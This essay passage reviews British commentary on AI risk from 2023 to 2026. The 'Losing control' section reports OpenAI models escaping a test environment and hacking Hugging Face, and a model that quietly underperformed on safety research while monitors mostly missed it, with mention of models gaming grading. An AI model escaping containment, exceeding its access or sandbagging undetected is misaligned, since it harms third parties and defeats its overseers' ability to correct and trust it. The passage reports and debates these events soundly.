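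At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, had second thoughts within two days and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) quoted Brooks's prediction that annoying machines, and then grumpy ones, would arrive long before belligerent ones. He expected to see new security risks coming well in advance. He still thought catastrophic risk was worth worrying about, because AI and robots affect the physical world directly and a single flaw can compromise every copy of a system.

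Naughton did not discuss the statement on Memex in the two and a half weeks after it came out. His column of 4 June was about Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer whose client was suing an airline over a knee allegedly injured by a drinks trolley. Schwartz had used ChatGPT for research and submitted more than half a dozen precedents, which the judge and the airline's lawyers could not find because ChatGPT had invented them. On 8 June Naughton recommended a lecture by the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who classed language models with writing, print and libraries as a "cultural technology", a means of using what other people have learned. In a post on his page *Friday 9 June, 2023*, he described the lecture as refreshing amid the "cacophony" over AI. On 11 June he wrote about the physical and political limits to computing power, according to his *Monday 19 June, 2023*. The Observer's answer to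 the statement came from Kenan Malik the same day.

### The arrest of Randal Reid

Malik (2023) opened *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines*, the version of the column on his own site, with the arrest of Randal Quran Reid, a young African American man. State police in Georgia stopped Reid in November 2022 as he drove into Atlanta. Police in Louisiana had warrants for him for two thefts in New Orleans, although he had never been to Louisiana. He spent six days in jail while his family paid thousands of dollars to lawyers in two states. The warrants turned out to be based entirely on a false facial recognition match. No police document mentioned the match, and the warrants referred instead to "a credible source".

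Malik acknowledged that such cases were few. But everyone US police were known to have arrested after a false match was black. He attributed this to the design of the software as well as to human bias. He thought that Reid's case should be central to the debate about AI, and that the "fantasy fears" in the Observer's headline helped to hide it.

Malik blamed people rather than the machine, because people had built the software, bought it, believed it, misdescribed it to a court and ignored Reid's protests. He borrowed the phrase "moral outsourcing" from Rumman Chowdhury, a social scientist and technologist, to describe blaming machines for such decisions. The idea is close to Chiang's point about McKinsey. Malik concluded that fear of AI encourages fatalism, because people who see the machine as the agent stop thinking of regulation as a way to shape how society uses it.

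This is a convincing account of what happened to Reid. But Malik also wrote that there is "no machine without a human" and probably never will be. Reid's case isn't evidence for that prediction, which Hinton disputed, and it may even lend some support to Hinton's view. People were involved at every stage, and several could have stopped the arrest, but none did, because they trusted the computer or found it convenient to. Someone worried about more capable machines could see the case as a small example of how people hand over control without anyone deciding that they should.

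Malik also asked why technology executives would keep spending billions on products they believed so dangerous. He suspected vanity and profit. Hinton, who no longer worked for a technology company, had already offered a different answer, that each company expects its competitors to continue if it stops. Malik's separate charge that the executives exaggerated what ChatGPT could do rested on his objection the previous December that the program did not understand what it wrote.

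### Whether present harms count against future ones

Reid's wrongful arrest is not evidence that extinction is unlikely, because facial recognition could jail innocent people whether or not advanced AI could later kill everyone. His case could count against the extinction statement only as a reason to spend attention, money or legislators' time on harms like his instead.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, with Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai and Arvind Narayanan, had made that kind of argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on the day the statement appeared. They granted that recent progress had perhaps increased the chance of a rogue AI wiping out humanity, but denied that preventing this was a global priority, since a priority has to be urgent as well as important. Against the signatories, they argued that if existing systems or their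 immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should immediately shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the danger instead depended on a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, they argued, harms already under way should come first.

They also expected that a "rogue human" using AI would cause any given disaster well before a rogue machine could. They thought that the industry's leaders were best placed to use AI to gain power, and that regulation on those leaders' terms would strengthen them further. They wanted institutions that would reduce present risks and prepare society for new ones, and asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supported building "god-like" AI.

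The dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which the danger is some years away but preparation takes just as long. Hendrycks's comparison with pandemics was about that case, because a government has to build its institutions before an outbreak. Lazar and colleagues also assumed that most signatories thought runaway AI was a way off, whereas Hinton had called machines "very close" to being more intelligent than people. If the danger were close, their ordering of priorities would be much harder to defend. Their best point, which holds on either timetable, is that there is little reason to trust a government with a harder problem if it can't stop police from misusing facial recognition.

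In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction crowds out concern for people like Reid. They ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a catastrophe. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. All groups rated those harms as more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the third and largest experiment found no such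 drop.

That is fairly good evidence against one version of the complaint. It doesn't settle Malik's, which was about what newspapers and politicians choose to discuss, and reading five headlines in an online survey is not much like following a month's news. Swoboda and colleagues looked at a related charge, that extinction warnings feed hype and investment. Funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the warnings had caused this, and thought ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation. One of them worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argued that warnings of extinction had failed to produce lasting public engagement, and that nearer threats to jobs, relationships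 and mental health raised more concern. If they are right, the extinction warnings did not do much to distract the public from those nearer threats.

### Danger in the headlines

*‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’* (Roe and Perkins, 2023) covers 671 British news headlines about AI from 1 January to 30 May 2023, sorted by theme. The monthly number rose from 38 in January to 195 in May. The paper classed 37%, the largest group, as warnings of "impending danger". Another 26% explained the technology or announced a product, 13% described something useful AI could do, and 11% were about its failures or misuse.

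The Guardian had 97 of the headlines, and 32% were warnings, compared with 47% for the Times and 50% for the Daily Star. The researchers counted Sunday papers with their daily sister titles, so the Guardian's total probably includes Observer headlines, but nobody can separate them. The "impending danger" category covered more than extinction, including a Daily Mail headline about robots putting a quarter of jobs at risk. The researchers stopped collecting headlines on the day of the extinction statement, so the sample misses most of the coverage that provoked Malik.

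The study complicates Naughton's old complaint about the press. In 2018 Brennen and colleagues found reporters repeating the industry's good news about its products. By May 2023 warnings outnumbered product news, but some of the most alarming headlines still quoted the industry. After Altman's testimony, the Telegraph's headline began "AI threatens 'significant harm', admits chatbot boss".

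## The 2023 claims tested against events to 2026

Naughton and Malik kept writing about AI for the Observer after the summer of 2023, and stayed on after it changed owners in April 2025. Malik's essay on knowledge and AI, *Knowledge Is More Than a Commodity* (2025), ran there that August, and in July 2026 Naughton mentioned on Memex that he was still writing for the paper. By then there was plenty of evidence about the claims of 2023, and Naughton had changed his mind about some of them.

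### The election forecast

The headline of Naughton's column on 13 August 2023 was a prediction that "a tsunami of AI misinformation" would shape the next year's elections. In the extract on Memex, Naughton argued that a very narrow margin might again decide the American presidency, so attention would turn to whatever might tip the balance. He named social media, which he thought the right had long been better at exploiting.

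Donald Trump won, but that doesn't show that fakes helped him. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised the pause letter, examined Wired magazine's collection of 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. In half of the cases nobody was trying to deceive voters, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The collection misses any fake that nobody noticed, but people should have noticed a tsunami of fakes.

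AI-generated political advertisements arrived in volume two years later. Nieman Lab reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) that spending on them in the November 2026 midterms was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure. About 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, but one advertisement showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue that its makers had invented. Naughton therefore expected the volume too early but correctly predicted which side would use AI more. The spending figures don't show whether anyone believed the advertisements or changed their vote because of them.

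Naughton was more optimistic in his column of 12 April 2026, where he suggested that AI might be "the centrist the world needs". He expected the column to get him into trouble with everyone. He drew on John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times, who had found that extreme views on both left and right were heavily overrepresented on social media compared with traditional media. The two columns are compatible because they concern different uses of AI. A campaign can use it to flood other people's feeds, while a voter who asks a chatbot a question may get a more moderate answer than the feed would have given.

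### The people who control AI

In November 2023 OpenAI's board sacked Sam Altman, then took him back within days. Malik (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation*, treated the affair as farce, but thought it revealed a contradiction in a company that wanted to profit from a technology its founders considered dangerous. He repeated that ChatGPT was superb at predicting words but understood almost nothing. He considered artificial general intelligence still remote, and quoted Grady Booch of IBM, who did not expect it even "in the lifetime of your children's children". Malik was more concerned that a few people already held power over the majority and could use technology to consolidate it.

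The new part of his argument was an attack on "alignment", the attempt to make AI follow human values and intentions. Malik asked whose values these were, since people disagree about free speech, privacy and much else. He added that algorithms are biased against minorities precisely because they are aligned with human values, having learned from a world full of discrimination. Here he confuses what people do with what they want. A program that copies the prejudice in old hiring records reproduces past behaviour that its owner may want to change. Malik also ignores the part of the definition about intentions. A machine can fail to do what its makers intended even if nobody disagrees about values.

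A week later Naughton turned to the European Union's AI law, under a headline about Europe's crackdown bending to lobbying. Governments and legislators disagreed about how to regulate general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Naughton estimated that only about 20 firms could afford to build them, because a respectable system needed thousands of chips at £26,000 each. Those firms could also afford lobbyists. Within a week of the column, negotiators reached a deal that kept obligations for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful, so the lobbyists had not won outright.

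On 11 December Naughton called the existential risks "overblown IMO" while recommending a review of *The Handover*, by the political theorist David Runciman, which argues that people have long lived under superhuman machines in the form of states and corporations. A week later he recommended *On being wrong about AI*, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, praising its "quiet reflectiveness". Naughton doubted that extending machine learning endlessly would produce general intelligence, but said this was "just an opinion". He described his own state of mind as "informed bewilderment", a phrase from the sociologist Manuel Castells. In March his bewilderment had been only half-informed. If he was sincerely bewildered about where the technology was going, he had little basis for calling its risks overblown, so the second post was better.

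### As mundane as Excel

In the same December post, Naughton reported that generative AI stood near the top of a well-known chart of technology hype, and predicted that it would soon start sliding towards realism. Weekly use of generative AI in six countries then rose from 34% in 2025 to 51% in 2026, and daily use from 16% to 28%, according to Reuters Institute figures in a Washington Post article excerpted on the technology blog The Overspill. People may still have become less excited about it, as they did about spreadsheets while offices were buying them.

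The habit was less established at work. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that 53% of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. That looks like an ordinary tool spreading at an ordinary pace. Naughton's blog gives the same impression. In August 2026 he asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to find out whether an old photograph of a man playing golf on a skyscraper girder was a fake. Its answer was that the photograph was genuine and showed a publicity stunt.

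Dull uses can still have large effects, as Naughton had suspected in 2023. A column that month was about British employment tribunals, where claims had risen by 39% in a year to 50,000. Bringing a case is free and needs no lawyer, and a chatbot can now give a weak complaint "three coats of prime legal verbiage". British employment law is also very broad, so chatbots were probably not the only cause. But tribunals had relied, without anyone planning it, on convincing claims being hard to write.

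The Excel comparison fits programming less well. In October 2026 Naughton wrote about Jeremy Scheff, a games developer who had written an obituary for his trade. Scheff had loved the logic puzzles, but found that with AI he was accomplishing great things with little effort or understanding. Naughton paired this with Anthropic's account of replacing git, the standard program for tracking changes to software. Git was struggling because the company's engineers had recently made 30,000 updates in a day. Anthropic used AI tools to build a replacement in five months, a job that might once have taken four years.

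Naughton concluded that programmers would survive, because many people can't say clearly what they want and need somebody to tease it out of them. He may be right about the jobs. But unlike VisiCalc, which did not write Excel, AI tools now do much of the work of building the systems that AI companies depend on. So although the comparison with a spreadsheet describes how most people encounter the technology, it is a poor guide to how fast the technology can change.

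### Likely words and new proofs

Browning and LeCun argued in 2023 that producing likely words would never be enough to make a chatbot converse as people do. Their argument often appeared alongside the much broader claim that a program trained to predict words can only rearrange what people have already written. Malik came close to that broader claim when he inferred from next-word prediction that general intelligence was far off.

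The broader claim was disproved in October 2026, when Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. 3SUM is the problem of determining whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The number of steps in known methods grew roughly with the square of the list's length, and computer scientists had based many other results on the assumption that no method could do substantially better. The paper refutes that assumption by lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, though the improvement would save no time in practice. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

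In November OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the shortest routes along the edges of many-sided shapes in high dimensions. Sophie Huiberts, who works on such problems, explained the result in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026). Lean, a program that checks every logical step, accepted the proof.

No training text contained these proofs. The models still produced one likely word after another, as a defender of the broader claim could point out, but that need not limit them. Given a correct first half of a proof, a good enough predictor will assign a high probability to the correct second half. Laboratories had also gone well beyond imitation by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check.

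None of this refutes Browning and LeCun's narrower claim. A proof checker can verify a proof whether or not the prover would be ashamed of lying, but there is no equivalent check on a conversation. The same distinction applies to an experiment that Naughton described in November. Researchers gave a language model a passage about medieval English churches to continue, trained a new model on the result, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation the output was a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Naughton feared that chatbots would degrade in this way as their own writing filled the web. The danger is real where nothing outside the model catches its errors, but in mathematics a proof checker can catch them.

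Naughton kept to Alison Gopnik's idea of language models as "cultural technologies". He compared opening Claude to entering a huge library with a tireless and occasionally overimaginative librarian. The comparison suits a chatbot answering questions, but it fits less well when a model produces a theorem that was not in its training data. A few days earlier he had recommended a version of the idea by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi that tries to address this difficulty. They compared modern AI to the Homeric songs that inspired Alexander, describing it as an epic that has absorbed vast amounts of practical knowledge and can now act out its own story. They denied that it was becoming an individual intelligence, but they no longer treated it as a passive store of knowledge.

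### Companies that ask for limits

In May 2023 Naughton wondered whether Altman's request for regulation was a ploy. He faced a similar question in April 2026, when Anthropic said that its new model, Mythos, was so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. He first thought Anthropic might be hyping the model, because OpenAI had tried the same stunt with early versions of its own. After reading Simon Willison, who thought there were enough signs to believe the claim, Naughton concluded that this was "a big deal".

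The evidence mostly supports his second thought. Anthropic's warning in April was good publicity, but it was also largely true. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In October security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found critical flaws in PHP, the software that assembles pages for much of the web. Many sites, including a bookmarking service that Naughton used for his work, went offline while their owners made repairs. His column described the models as zombies loose on the internet, sniffing out weaknesses, but in this case the people who found the flaws reported them, and the makers of PHP issued a fix.

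On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further than Altman had in the Senate. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). To test for dangerous ability, they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, the same skill many people had cited in 2023 to belittle chatbots.

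Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that limiting it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success instead of by predicting text. These objections are serious, but they come from a competitor, and a reader of Naughton's 2023 column could suspect both companies of wanting a measure that favours their own products.

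There is less reason to be suspicious of a ceiling on the most capable models than there was of licences, because a ceiling would restrict the leading developers first. But if those developers agreed on the ceiling among themselves, they would decide where to set it, and the agreement could protect them from having to outdo one another. Governments could remove much of that worry by setting the limit and measuring compliance themselves.

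By then employees had joined in. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes an AI newsletter, reported that around 1,337 people at the major Western laboratories had signed a statement asking the American government to help pace AI progress. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt", according to *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026). His denial alone is weak evidence, but someone promoting a company would be unlikely to resign from it. The same week Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to the newsletter *AI #185*.

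Naughton had proposed his own rules that July, in a speech he wrote for the king to read on behalf of Andy Burnham, who was about to become prime minister. Naughton wanted Britain to make companies disclose alarming incidents and to ban the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". He had complained for years that the industry set the terms of debate. His proposal was a practical response, but an incident exposed a gap in it within weeks.

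### Losing control

Malik wrote in November 2023 that machines exercising power over people was "speculation unwarranted by current developments". In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's latest models broke out of a test environment that the company had called highly isolated, and hacked Hugging Face, a New York company that supplies tools for building AI. On 3 August Naughton recommended an account by the journalist Shakeel Hashim and called it "a big story". OpenAI said the models had gone to extreme lengths to achieve a narrow goal in a test, and had broken into Hugging Face's systems because that was a good way to achieve it, not to harm the company.

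The attack is close to what Hinton described in May 2023, when he argued that a program given a harmless goal might seek control as a step towards it. It is also a failure of the half of alignment that Malik had not addressed, because nobody at OpenAI intended it. The company had deliberately switched off safeguards that might have prevented the attack, so people certainly played a part, as Malik always insisted, but none of them chose Hugging Face as a target. Because the attack happened inside OpenAI, a ban on releasing dangerous models would not have stopped it.

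Nobody died, and Naughton compared the incident to a canary in a mine. He thought a similar attack could get into critical national infrastructure. But his column that week was about a different danger. It described the economist Branko Milanović's sketch of a society with a few thousand technology lords at the top and a surplus population at the bottom, and said this dystopia would be caused by how people share the gains from AI, "not by malicious AI". In November he recommended Erik Larsen's essay on the Hugging Face affair as the best overview he had seen. Larsen advises starting with technical questions, such as what objective the engineers specified and what tools and permissions the system had.

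That is sensible, and the danger remains without the science fiction. Russell had always worried that engineers would give a very capable machine the wrong objective. This does not require malice, and getting the objective right the first time matters more as machines become more capable.

OpenAI reported a subtler problem in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). On matched coding tasks, its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the drop. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thought that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. The gap is modest and far from a takeover, but it is relevant to the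 usual reassurance that people will notice when a system stops cooperating.

In November, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the practice of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He feared that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they were learning to game the grading. The Hugging Face attack fits his account of the cause but doesn't establish his timetable, which also depends on how capable the models become and how well people defend themselves.

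Other experts still rejected the fear. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that agents built on language models are too uneven and limited to become superintelligent on their own. In a follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were unable to create a superintelligence. The models are uneven, but some of the things they do best, such as hacking, are dangerous even without superintelligence.

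Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), were more careful. They expected AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but thought people and organisations would set the pace of its effects. They saw a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also took seriously the possibility that AI would automate AI research, and wanted societies to become more resilient. This is probably the best case against panic, and it no longer depends on dismissing the underlying fear as fantasy.

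The response to a school bombing in 2026 illustrates Malik's other argument, that fear of machines lets people escape blame. On 28 February American forces bombed a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, and killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them young girls. Politicians and journalists asked whether Claude had chosen the target. In a Guardian essay that Naughton recommended in April, Kevin Baker replied that the targeting ran on a different system, Maven, and that a military database still classified the school as a military facility. Satellite images showed that the building had been separated from the neighbouring base by 2016 at the latest, but nobody had updated the entry.
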